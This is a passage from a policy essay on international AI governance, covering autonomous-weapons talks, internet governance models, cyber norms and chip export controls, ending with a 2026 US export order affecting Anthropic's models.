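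If enough states are persuaded, the norm reaches a tipping point and then spreads quickly in a "cascade", as governments join largely because they want others to think well of them. Finnemore and Sikkink estimated that norms rarely reach the tipping point before about a third of all states have accepted them. It also matters which states accept the norm, since it cannot achieve its purpose without certain "critical" ones. Finally, the norm becomes a habit that soldiers, lawyers and officials learn in training and hardly discuss.

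The campaign against anti-personnel land mines fits this pattern well. About 60 states, close to a third of the total, supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December. But many other norms never reach a tipping point, and the theory does not predict how long each stage should last. It also does not show that treaties should wait, since states joined the land mine cascade by signing one.

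### Human control over the use of force

The norm that humans should control the use of force has clearly passed the first stage. Its promoters include the International Committee of the Red Cross, the coalition Stop Killer Robots, and governments such as Austria's. By 2019 they had enough support for the states meeting in Geneva to agree that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

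The norm also appears to have passed the tipping point, at least by numbers. In December 2025, 164 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution that stressed the human role in the use of force, and only six voted against. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a binding agreement on autonomous weapons (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). But the norm still lacks the support of its critical states. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against the resolution and China abstained, and a limit on autonomous weapons would achieve little if these four ignored it.

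Russia, the United States, Austria and Pakistan do not openly reject human control. Russia told the September 2026 meeting that such control was important for obeying the laws of war, but each state should decide what form it takes. According to Bruun and colleagues, the United States treats human judgment and control as useful ways to comply with the law and denies that the law already requires them. Austria and Pakistan say it does. By Finnemore's distinction, human control is so far closer to a principle than a norm. States have agreed on the phrase but not on what a commander must do, which suggests that rules about conduct need definitions too.

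Some armed forces have begun to make human control a habit. Under a Pentagon directive first issued in 2012, designers must let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so American military lawyers and engineers have worked with the idea for years. Using autonomous weapons may also be becoming a habit. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armed drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet widely.

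### What Washington promoted and then dropped

The main American contribution is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the State Department launched in February 2023 and revised that November. It is a political commitment, and endorsing states agree that their armed forces should:

- review military AI for compliance with international law, especially the laws of war;
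- have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, including weapons;
- give each system a clearly defined use, and test it for that use throughout its life;
- train the people who use it to understand its limits and not trust it too readily;
- build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The declaration bans no weapon and sets up no body to judge compliance. The February version stated that humans should stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version left this out. Joe Biden and Xi agreed on the point a year later. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but China and Russia had not.

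The declaration's present standing is weak. The UN secretary-general still listed it among current initiatives in a June 2025 report, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* describes its work on helping other countries build expertise as "previously done" and suggests that another forum take over that work.

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summit series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both endorsed the modest statement from the first summit, at The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the next year, the United States endorsed a more detailed document and China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither signed. *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration,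 although it was not binding. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine endorsed it, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*.

Delegates gave two explanations. UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use* reports that some delegates said tension between the United States and its European allies had made governments wary of signing joint texts. BTW Media reported that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma" in which states support responsible use but fear a disadvantage if their adversaries ignore the rules.

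American votes at the UN changed in a similar way. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which covered only civilian uses and passed without a vote. Later that year it voted for resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI in general, but in 2025 it voted against the new versions of both. It also opposed a resolution asking nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, which passed in committee by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. Bruun and colleagues attribute the change on autonomous weapons partly to the new administration and partly to geopolitical tension and objections to the text.

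*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation, which explained its vote on the military AI resolution by warning of a path towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution's main practical step was three days of informal discussion in Geneva, so the American objection went well beyond binding law. This is a problem for anyone who expects Washington to lead on voluntary norms.

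### The autonomous weapons conference of November 2026

The choice between voluntary norms and law became urgent at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty has 128 parties and restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block any decision.

In preparation, an expert group had held 30 days of formal meetings over three years. On 4 September 2026 it adopted a report that described what a lethal autonomous weapon is and explained why human judgment and control are necessary to comply with the law. The American delegation praised both parts and noted that agreement on a description had "long eluded us". But Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, and Brazil regretted the loss of references to whether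 the weapons are reliable and predictable, and whether anyone can trace what they did.

Even so, many states thought the text was good enough to start negotiating. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 had said so in September 2025 and more than 70 a year later. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open talks on a legally binding protocol, to be finished by 2028. During the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

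The United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions, according to JURIST, a legal news service. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and had told the September meeting that such weapons could reduce the harm of war.

The decisive talks took place behind closed doors. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the text changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account is unusually detailed.

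| Point in the talks | What states would commit to |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Nothing settled; "consider and formulate" proposed as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiating a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
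| Saturday, about 2:00 | To "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | To "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly refused both the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold also holds the United States responsible for weakening the text earlier in the week, but the account of the last hours is mainly about Russia, so it is less clear how hard the Americans pushed at the end.

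The expert group will now work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The consensus rule shaped this outcome because states that wanted a treaty kept making concessions to get an agreement, while states content with existing law lost nothing if the talks were delayed or failed. Whatever the group produces will also require consensus.

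### Delay or groundwork

Treaty campaigners reply that governments use voluntary norms and further study to put off law. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, complained after the 2026 review conference that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, expected two more years of delay. Stop Killer Robots had likewise called the result of the previous review conference, in 2021, "shockingly short" of what was necessary. The ICRC, which is more cautious in public than the campaign groups, also regretted that the 2026 conference had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules immediately.

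The campaigners worry that armies will keep buying autonomous weapons while diplomats talk, until the weapons are too common to regulate. Finnemore and Sikkink's theory partly supports this fear, because soldiers can form habits around a weapon as easily as around a restriction.

The United States has argued that a treaty on autonomous weapons needs agreement on substance first. A State Department spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that negotiating a binding text despite "fundamental divergences" was "likely to fail". The spokesperson said governments should begin by clarifying how existing law restricts these weapons, and could then develop a treaty responsibly. The United States and five allies had already drafted a proposal along these lines. In September 2026 the American delegation asked for more meetings, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about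 how armed forces apply the law. It described these exchanges as a confidence-building measure that would also help in drafting an instrument.

States have asked somewhat more of the expert group over time. In 2021 they told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), and in 2026 they asked for the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the 2026 request a "significant achievement", though she allowed that the glass might be half empty.

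However, the campaigners have the stronger argument about the American position. In 2023 the United States presented clarification as a step toward a possible treaty. By September 2026 states had agreed on a description of the weapons and on the importance of human judgment, and the American delegation celebrated both. Two months later the United States still preferred non-binding norms, and it has not said how much more clarity would justify a treaty. Singapore's objection is harder to dismiss because it concerns who would join, which better drafting would not change.

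States that want a treaty could go around the consensus rule. Panama has suggested using Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of members can call a conference to consider new protocols. Supporters could also turn to the General Assembly, which decides by vote, or negotiate outside the UN, as governments did over land mines. South Korea and South Africa have warned that moving the talks would split the effort, and Russia, China and the United States could stay away. All three stayed out of the land mine treaty. Most countries joined it anyway, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since withdrawn, citing the threat from Russia.

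## The case for governing AI as the internet is governed

Treaties and agreements on state conduct both leave the decisions to governments. But companies rather than governments build frontier AI, and they may release several new models while diplomats are still settling an agenda. The internet developed under similar conditions, and many of the people who run it think AI should have the same multi-stakeholder governance.

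Advocates of governing AI like the internet want to avoid the slow treaty-making used for telephone networks. In 1988 governments agreed on the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty on how national telephone networks connect and pay each other. Pepper and Sharp, who worked for the network equipment maker Cisco, recall that most telephone companies were then state monopolies and that hardly any internet traffic crossed borders. Governments first revised the treaty in 2012, and the new version took effect in 2015. Between 1988 and 2012, engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published more than 5,000 technical documents.

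Supporters also point out that officials depend on developers to tell them what a new model can do, and that companies find a rule easier to apply if they helped write it. *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), from DENIC, which runs Germany's .de domain, describes a camp with roots in the internet community that would extend principles such as openness, transparency and bottom-up policy-making to AI instead of starting again. The internet governance model also has a political advantage because American governments of both parties have supported it.

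### How the internet bodies work

The IETF has no formal membership. Anyone can join its mailing lists, and participants speak for themselves, not their employers. An engineer who wants a new standard posts a draft, and a working group debates and revises it, often while programmers try it out in real software. The group then needs "rough consensus", not a majority vote. The chair judges whether the group has properly considered every objection, even if it has not accepted them all. One engineer who finds a serious flaw can therefore hold up a draft that a hundred others like. At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal, which shows roughly how much support it has without a count that a company could win by sending more staff. After a wider review, a steering group approves the standard and the IETF publishes it free of charge.

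ICANN has more direct power over a smaller field. Computers find each other by number, and the domain name system translates names into those numbers. The system starts from the root zone file, which lists every ending, such as .org or .de, and the computers that hold the records for each. ICANN manages this file, gives blocks of numbers to five regional registries, and keeps the lists of technical codes that IETF standards need. Its board makes policy with input from domain sellers, network operators, businesses, non-commercial users and governments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*. Governments sit on an advisory committee. ICANN enforces its policies through contracts, and a company that breaks the terms can lose the right to sell domain names.

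The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) only holds discussions. The UN created it after governments failed to agree on who should control domain names, and more than 170 countries and regions now hold smaller versions of its annual meeting.

### How Washington gave up its control

The US government had authority over domain names because the Defense Department had paid for the early network and contractors kept the central lists, though no American law granted that authority. By 1998 the internet had become a commercial network, and the Clinton administration handed its management to the newly founded ICANN. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, kept a contract that required its approval for each change to the root zone file. The Congressional Research Service calls this role clerical, and NTIA never refused a change. But the contract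 also made the United States a "backstop" that could step in if ICANN went bankrupt or an outside group captured it. No other government had that position, and some wanted the UN to take over.

Their best opportunity came in Dubai in December 2012, when the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, met to revise the 1988 treaty. Some governments wanted the treaty to cover internet names and addresses and to recognise each state's right to regulate its "national segment" of the internet. Russia, China, Saudi Arabia and five other states announced a draft that would give governments the right to manage names and numbers. The United States, Britain and others kept all of this out of the treaty, although a non-binding resolution encouraged the ITU to take a larger part in internet policy.

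On the second-to-last night, delegates turned to a clause that would give states a right of access to international telecommunications. The clause was aimed at American and European sanctions on Sudan and Cuba. Iran called for a vote, the only formal one of the conference, and the clause passed. The United States then announced that it would not sign. Of the 151 states present, 89 signed, including Russia, China, Brazil and the Arab states. Fifty-five did not, including the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia and most of Europe, and the other seven were not entitled to sign.

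The early proposals for the Dubai conference support the description Americans often give of it, as the defeat of a UN takeover, but the final treaty did not mention the internet. Pepper and Sharp think disagreement over the clause on access did more than any other to split the conference. In an editorial published by VOA, the state broadcaster, the American government instead objected to the internet resolution and to a vague definition that might extend the treaty to private networks. Refusing to sign did the United States little harm, because the internet did not depend on the treaty.

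Six months later Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how widely the United States monitored internet traffic, and the country's special role became harder to defend. In October 2013 the main technical organisations called for all stakeholders, including all governments, to oversee ICANN on an equal footing. In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would let its contract lapse if the internet community could agree on a replacement. It ruled out any plan to replace it with a government or intergovernmental body.

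The community took two years to agree. The groups responsible for numbers and technical codes finished their plans by January 2015. Domain names were harder because ICANN managed them itself, and without NTIA nobody outside would supervise that work. The final plan moved the work to a subsidiary, set up a committee of customers to monitor it, and let ICANN's constituent groups reject budgets and remove directors. Critics in Congress feared that hostile governments or the UN would gain influence, and four states sued to stop the transfer. A federal court in Texas refused to intervene, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

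Lawrence Strickling, the head of NTIA, had argued that extending the contract would "embolden authoritarian regimes" to demand UN control. Access Now's *Statement in Support of Completing the IANA Transition on September 30, 2016* (2016), which other civil society groups signed, likewise argued that the transfer would remove an excuse for such demands. Privatisation had also been the plan since 1998.

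The US government gave up a veto it had never used and in return largely set the terms. ICANN stayed under California law, no other government took over, and American officials kept their seat on the advisory committee. The gain was mostly defensive, and nobody can know what other governments would have done if the contract had continued. No intergovernmental body has taken charge of domain names in the ten years since, but some governments still want one to have a larger role. The ITU's conference in Doha in November 2026 received proposals on internet identifiers and the security of domain names, and some members wanted to reopen the treaty from Dubai. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* notes that the ITU did not explain in its closing announcement how these disputes ended.

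### The UN review of December 2025

The UN's position on internet governance dates from a 2005 summit in Tunis. Governments there endorsed a role for companies and civil society but reserved decisions on international public policy for themselves. The General Assembly reviews the arrangement every ten years, and the United States had long helped write texts that everyone could accept.

In April 2025 the United States broke with that habit. At a UN commission in Geneva, American diplomats forced a vote on a routine resolution about the review and lost 33 to 1. They objected to references to climate change, gender and the UN's development goals. They also called for protecting the multi-stakeholder model, but the Atlantic Council's *How the US retreat from the UN endangers the future* argues that the vote harmed it. Many developing countries see little value in the model unless it serves their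 development, and China was ready to present itself as the champion of development.

The final talks in New York nearly collapsed. CircleID's *WSIS+20* reports that governments challenged 55 of the draft's 127 paragraphs and that the American delegation indicated it would probably call another vote. Leading American technology organisations then urged the State Department in a letter to keep supporting the IGF. On 17 December the United States let the text pass by consensus but listed its objections. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025), the delegation expressed "serious reservations" about any standard that "legitimizes international governance of the Internet" and strongly supported the multi-stakeholder model. It also opposed references to the UN's new scientific panel on AI and described a planned AI fellowship programme as more bureaucracy.

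The review made the IGF a permanent UN forum. Some governments had wanted a separate track where they could negotiate recommendations, but they settled for a dialogue among governments in which everyone else takes part. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group that had wanted the IGF to become independent, wonders whether the forum will make the UN more open or the UN will make internet governance more governmental. The drafting process is not encouraging, because governments praised cooperation with companies and civil society but did not let either watch the final negotiations.

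In 2026 the IGF planned new working networks on AI and three other subjects. Its first annual meeting since it became permanent opens in Nairobi on 14 December. CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026* (2026) argues that governments now exercise much of their power over the internet through security policy and criminal law, while the older bodies remain formally unchanged.

### What AI has copied

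**Technical standards.** In December 2023 the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should identify and manage the risks of its AI systems. Outside auditors can certify companies that follow it. The standard covers management procedures and does not limit what a model can do. The European Union relies on industry experts to write the detailed standards for its AI law. The experts missed their 2025 deadline, and the European Commission then proposed delaying some of the law's main requirements. In Doha, ITU members agreed to advance AI standards for security and interoperability, the ability of different systems to work together.

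Companies have moved fastest on interoperability. In November 2024 the AI developer Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it within months. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

**Industry forums.** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop shared safety practices, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their models. The forum is narrower than the IETF because outsiders cannot just turn up and object. The G7 group of rich democracies issued its Hiroshima code of conduct in 2023. Developers publish reports on how they manage risks, and the OECD, an organisation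 of mostly rich countries, runs the reporting system. DENIC considers the reports useful but of limited relevance, because some important developers do not feel obliged to submit one.

An international network of public institutes that test AI models includes Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, but not China. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name reflected a narrower focus on measurement.

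Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 as they completed their first joint guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), on automated tests of language models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it. The guidance advises evaluators to decide first what they want to find out, then choose suitable tests and record the settings so that others can compare results. It also advises them to try repeatedly to draw out a model's abilities, because a poor result may only mean that the tester asked badly. The network plans to cover AI agents next.

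The network's work is the closest thing in AI governance to the IETF's, since specialists are agreeing on methods that others can choose to adopt. The network has also survived a change of American policy. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, promised that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous methods in the network. But the network cannot make a developer submit a model or act on a bad result.

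### Why safety standards are harder

A company that ignores the IETF's basic rules for sending data has a product that cannot reach anyone, and the loss grows as more people use the standard. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. Everyone gains from doing the same thing, so hardly anyone has a reason to cheat. But a laboratory that skips an expensive safety test can still sell its model and may reach the market sooner, while other people bear much of the harm from an accident.

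The internet has had the same difficulty with standards that mainly protect people other than those asked to follow them. In 2000 the IETF recommended that network operators block data with forged return addresses, which attackers use to hide and to flood their targets with traffic. Operators pay for the filtering, but it benefits possible victims elsewhere, and many networks still do not filter. Websites can also publish a file, in a format the IETF standardised in 2022, that lists the pages automated programs should not visit. The format works only if those programs' owners choose to respect it, and publishers have accused several AI companies of ignoring it.

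AI also has no clear equivalent of the root zone file. Someone has to coordinate domain names, because two websites cannot share one. DENIC describes sceptics, mostly from business and computer science, who argue that data and algorithms need no such coordination and can hardly be subject to it. ICANN has kept to a narrow task, and a contributor to CircleID asked whether an AI body could survive if it tried to govern both the models and their uses in society.

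### The UN's cyber norms

Engineers cannot settle how governments attack each other over the internet, so states have tried voluntary rules. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven norms for state conduct in cyberspace. Most ask for cooperation, such as reporting software flaws and answering requests for help. Three are prohibitions. A state should not:

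- intentionally damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids, in breach of international law;
- harm the emergency teams that respond to cyberattacks in other countries;
- knowingly let others use its territory for unlawful cyberattacks.

On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all UN members to follow the norms. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this attack and others, including NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017. The White House put the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion. Russia denied responsibility, and it does not extradite its citizens.

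The norm against damaging infrastructure does not clearly forbid preparing to damage it. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had hidden in the networks of American energy, water and transport companies, apparently so that they could disrupt those services in a crisis. China denied the accusation.

Governments wrote these norms, so the breaches do not show that the IETF or ICANN failed. But they do show that the internet's institutions, which kept a worldwide network connected, did not restrain states that wanted to use it for attacks. The Carnegie Endowment treats cyberspace as a "cautionary tale" for AI, in which disputes among major powers badly fragmented governance. Many of the dangers people fear from AI, such as deliberate misuse and a careless race between developers, also come from a lack of restraint.

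### The defenders' reply

Supporters of the norms answer that a rule can be useful even when states break it. All UN members endorsed the eleven norms again in 2021, and governments cite them when they jointly blame an attacker. Without an agreed standard, victims would first have to argue that the conduct was wrong. This is a fair point about diplomacy, but the norms offer little practical help to the victims of an attack on a power station.

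A more promising reply is that companies can enforce safety rules on each other if some of them control access to customers. Browser makers do this on the internet. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate that confirms the site's identity. Browser makers and certificate companies agree on security rules in an industry body, the CA/Browser Forum, and browser makers need no treaty or regulator to stop accepting certificates from a company that breaks them. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt within weeks. From 2017 Google and Mozilla phased out certificates from Symantec, a much larger company, because it had repeatedly failed to follow the rules.

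Cloud companies, app stores, insurers and large customers could also act as gatekeepers for AI by refusing models that had not passed agreed tests, and the protocols that connect AI agents to other software could require security checks. The institutes' work on comparable testing would help, because gatekeepers need results they can trust.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest cloud services and also develop AI models or invest in companies that do, so they may hesitate to enforce rules that would hurt their own business. A developer can use its most capable model internally without an outside gatekeeper's approval, and anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model. The few companies that make advanced chips could do more to stop a developer than an app store could, but governments already restrict where those chips may go.

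## The case for control by suppliers and allies

Governments can restrict the sale of advanced chips without the buyers' consent. A treaty binds only the states that join it, but a country that cannot make a product has to accept the terms of those that can. Some American officials therefore expect little from global institutions. They want the few countries that make the key inputs to decide who may buy them, supplying friendly countries generously and refusing rivals.

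### The Trump administration's reasons

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) set out this position. It proposed to deny adversaries advanced compute and to export American chips, models, software and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", because those countries would otherwise buy from rivals. The White House complained that too many efforts by the UN, the OECD, the G7, ICANN and other bodies had favoured "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. It still wanted to agree on export controls with partner countries, while "avoiding the sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies".

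Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, made the argument to the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. He rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. According to the UN transcript, he argued that broad over-regulation stifles innovation and concentrates power, which makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He also called the idea that AI could destroy humanity, or "so-called existential risk", an ideological fixation.

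Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, drew a different lesson from nuclear energy than treaty supporters do. He regretted that the world had "abandoned" nuclear power for decades and did not want it to abandon AI out of fear. In his view, rules about speculative dangers protect established companies and shut poorer countries out, so AI governance "must be local".

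Other officials repeated the message through 2026. In June the State Department hosted a summit of Pax Silica, its initiative to link friendly countries along the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau urged guests to "dispel the myth of AI global governance", and that more than 20 countries supported an American declaration on AI's opportunities. In September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) reports that he also repeated his view that warnings about AI safety are a hoax, but said American law enforcement would rein in the industry if necessary. The next day Kratsios told the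 Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports both this statement and a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, so the administration does not object to every agreement with a rival.

These reasons are not all consistent. In its Action Plan, the White House warned that frontier models may help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and nuclear weapons, and it recommended testing for those dangers. If safety warnings are a hoax, the only remaining reason to withhold chips from China is military and commercial competition. The plan supports the more consistent position that some of the dangers are real and that Washington and its allies should manage them.

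### How supplier groups work

India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research, with heavy water from the United States. The NPT offered no remedy, because India had never joined it. France, a major exporter, had not joined either. Seven supplier countries, including France and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975, and the group published its guidelines in 1978. The guidelines required a buyer to promise not to make nuclear explosives, accept IAEA safeguards on what it bought, guard it against theft, and ask the supplier before passing sensitive items on.

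The Nuclear Suppliers Group's first list covered equipment made specially for nuclear work. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had bought much of what it needed as ordinary industrial goods, so in 1992 the group added a list of dual-use items such as precision machine tools. Its members also agreed to sell reactors and fuel to non-nuclear states only if those states had put all their nuclear material under safeguards.

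The Australia Group does similar work for chemical and biological goods. In 1984 UN investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, and some of the ingredients turned out to have come from Western companies through normal trade. Exporting countries had different rules, so a buyer refused by one government could try another. In 1985 Australia invited the exporters to compare their lists of controlled goods, and the group later added microbes, toxins and laboratory equipment.

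The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use technology, replaced a stricter Cold War body, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The United States and its allies had used CoCom to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, and any member could veto another's request for an exception. They dissolved it in 1994. Russia then became a founding member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which gave no member a veto over another's sales.

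Members of the three present groups agree on their lists in a similar way. A government proposes a technical description of an item, usually with a performance threshold. Specialists from the member states argue over where to set the threshold, since a low one catches harmless goods and a high one misses useful equipment. Every member must accept the entry before it goes on the list, and each then writes it into its own law. A company that wants to export the item applies to its own government for a licence, and the government considers the buyer, the stated use and the risk that someone will divert the goods. The other members have no vote on the licence, but they learn of refusals.

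| Group | Started | Members | Major suppliers outside | When another member has already refused the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1950, ended 1994 | The United States and its main allies | Soviet Union, China | Any member could veto an exception |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 governments, including the United States, Russia and China | India, Pakistan | For dual-use goods, consult the member that refused before approving |
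| Australia Group | 1985 | 42 countries and the European Union | China, Russia | Consult the member that refused before approving |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 countries, including Russia | China | Free to approve, but must report sales of the more sensitive items afterwards |

A member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group that defies the others faces little more than complaints. In 2001 Russia shipped fuel to India's Tarapur power station under an exception meant for safety emergencies, although nearly all the other members rejected its reading of the exception. China has built reactors in Pakistan since joining the group in 2004, arguing that an earlier contract covers them. The United States instead sought to change the rules, and in 2008 it persuaded the members to exempt India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's formation.

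Punishment for violators has usually come from one powerful member acting alone. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly sold the Soviet Union milling equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. CoCom had no penalties of its own, but Congress shut Toshiba Machine out of the American market for three years.

Because decisions require consensus, one member can also stop a list from keeping up with technology. Russia has blocked many new entries at Wassenaar since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In response, the United States and several partners adopted matching national controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking in 2024, without waiting for the group to agree.

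### Chips as the controlled input

American controls on AI chips resemble CoCom more than the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group because both superpowers wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. The United States and its allies use the chip controls against a rival superpower, China, which has no reason to help enforce them.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring companies to get a licence, which it would normally refuse, to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. American companies do not make everything a chip factory needs. ASML in the Netherlands is the only commercial maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and Japanese companies supply other essential tools. The Dutch and Japanese governments introduced similar controls in 2023.

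Washington can also press allies through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. In 2020 it used the rule to make Taiwan's TSMC, the leading manufacturer of advanced chips, stop supplying the Chinese company Huawei. The White House's Action Plan proposes using the same rule, along with tariffs, against partners that "backfill" by selling what American companies are not allowed to sell.

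Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fall just within US export limits. Its H800 met the 2022 rules because it exchanged data with other chips more slowly, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a leading model on about two thousand of them. The Commerce Department extended the rules to cover the H800 in 2023, and Nvidia then produced the weaker H20. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

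The Commerce Department put the change into its rules in January 2026 and began to consider H200 applications case by case. Its conditions included independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments at half the volume sold to American customers. Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips stayed off limits. Supporters of the sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and take customers from Huawei. But the White House had written months earlier that denying compute to adversaries was a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security". It is harder for Washington to ask the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales for that reason while it takes a share of the proceeds from Nvidia's sales.

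Smuggling weakens the controls further. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Officials cannot easily judge whether the policy works when the estimates vary this widely. In its Action Plan, the White House suggested using features that let a chip confirm its location. Inspectors could also use these features to count chips under a treaty.

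### What partners get

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to American chips. Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it that May, and Kratsios later complained that the rule had put partners such as India in a "supposed second tier". The administration replaced it with a sales campaign, the American AI Exports Program, which offers packages of chips, data centres, models and applications. Kratsios said that buyers would own the infrastructure American companies built for them. In New Delhi he announced that American development and export banks would help poorer countries pay, and that volunteers in a new branch of the Peace Corps would help them use the technology.

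The programme recalls Atoms for Peace, which offered access in exchange for restraint. The White House, however, asks AI partners to meet American security requirements and keep sensitive technology from China, but does not ask them to limit what they build. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the aim as worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models. Norms could spread this way without negotiation, because customers tend to adopt the rules that come with a product.

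It is doubtful that the programme gives Washington that influence. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that it could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. Washington would gain little leverage by approving deals it was always going to permit.

### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against an American AI model for the first time. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the department's letter to Anthropic. According to the company, the letter required it to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

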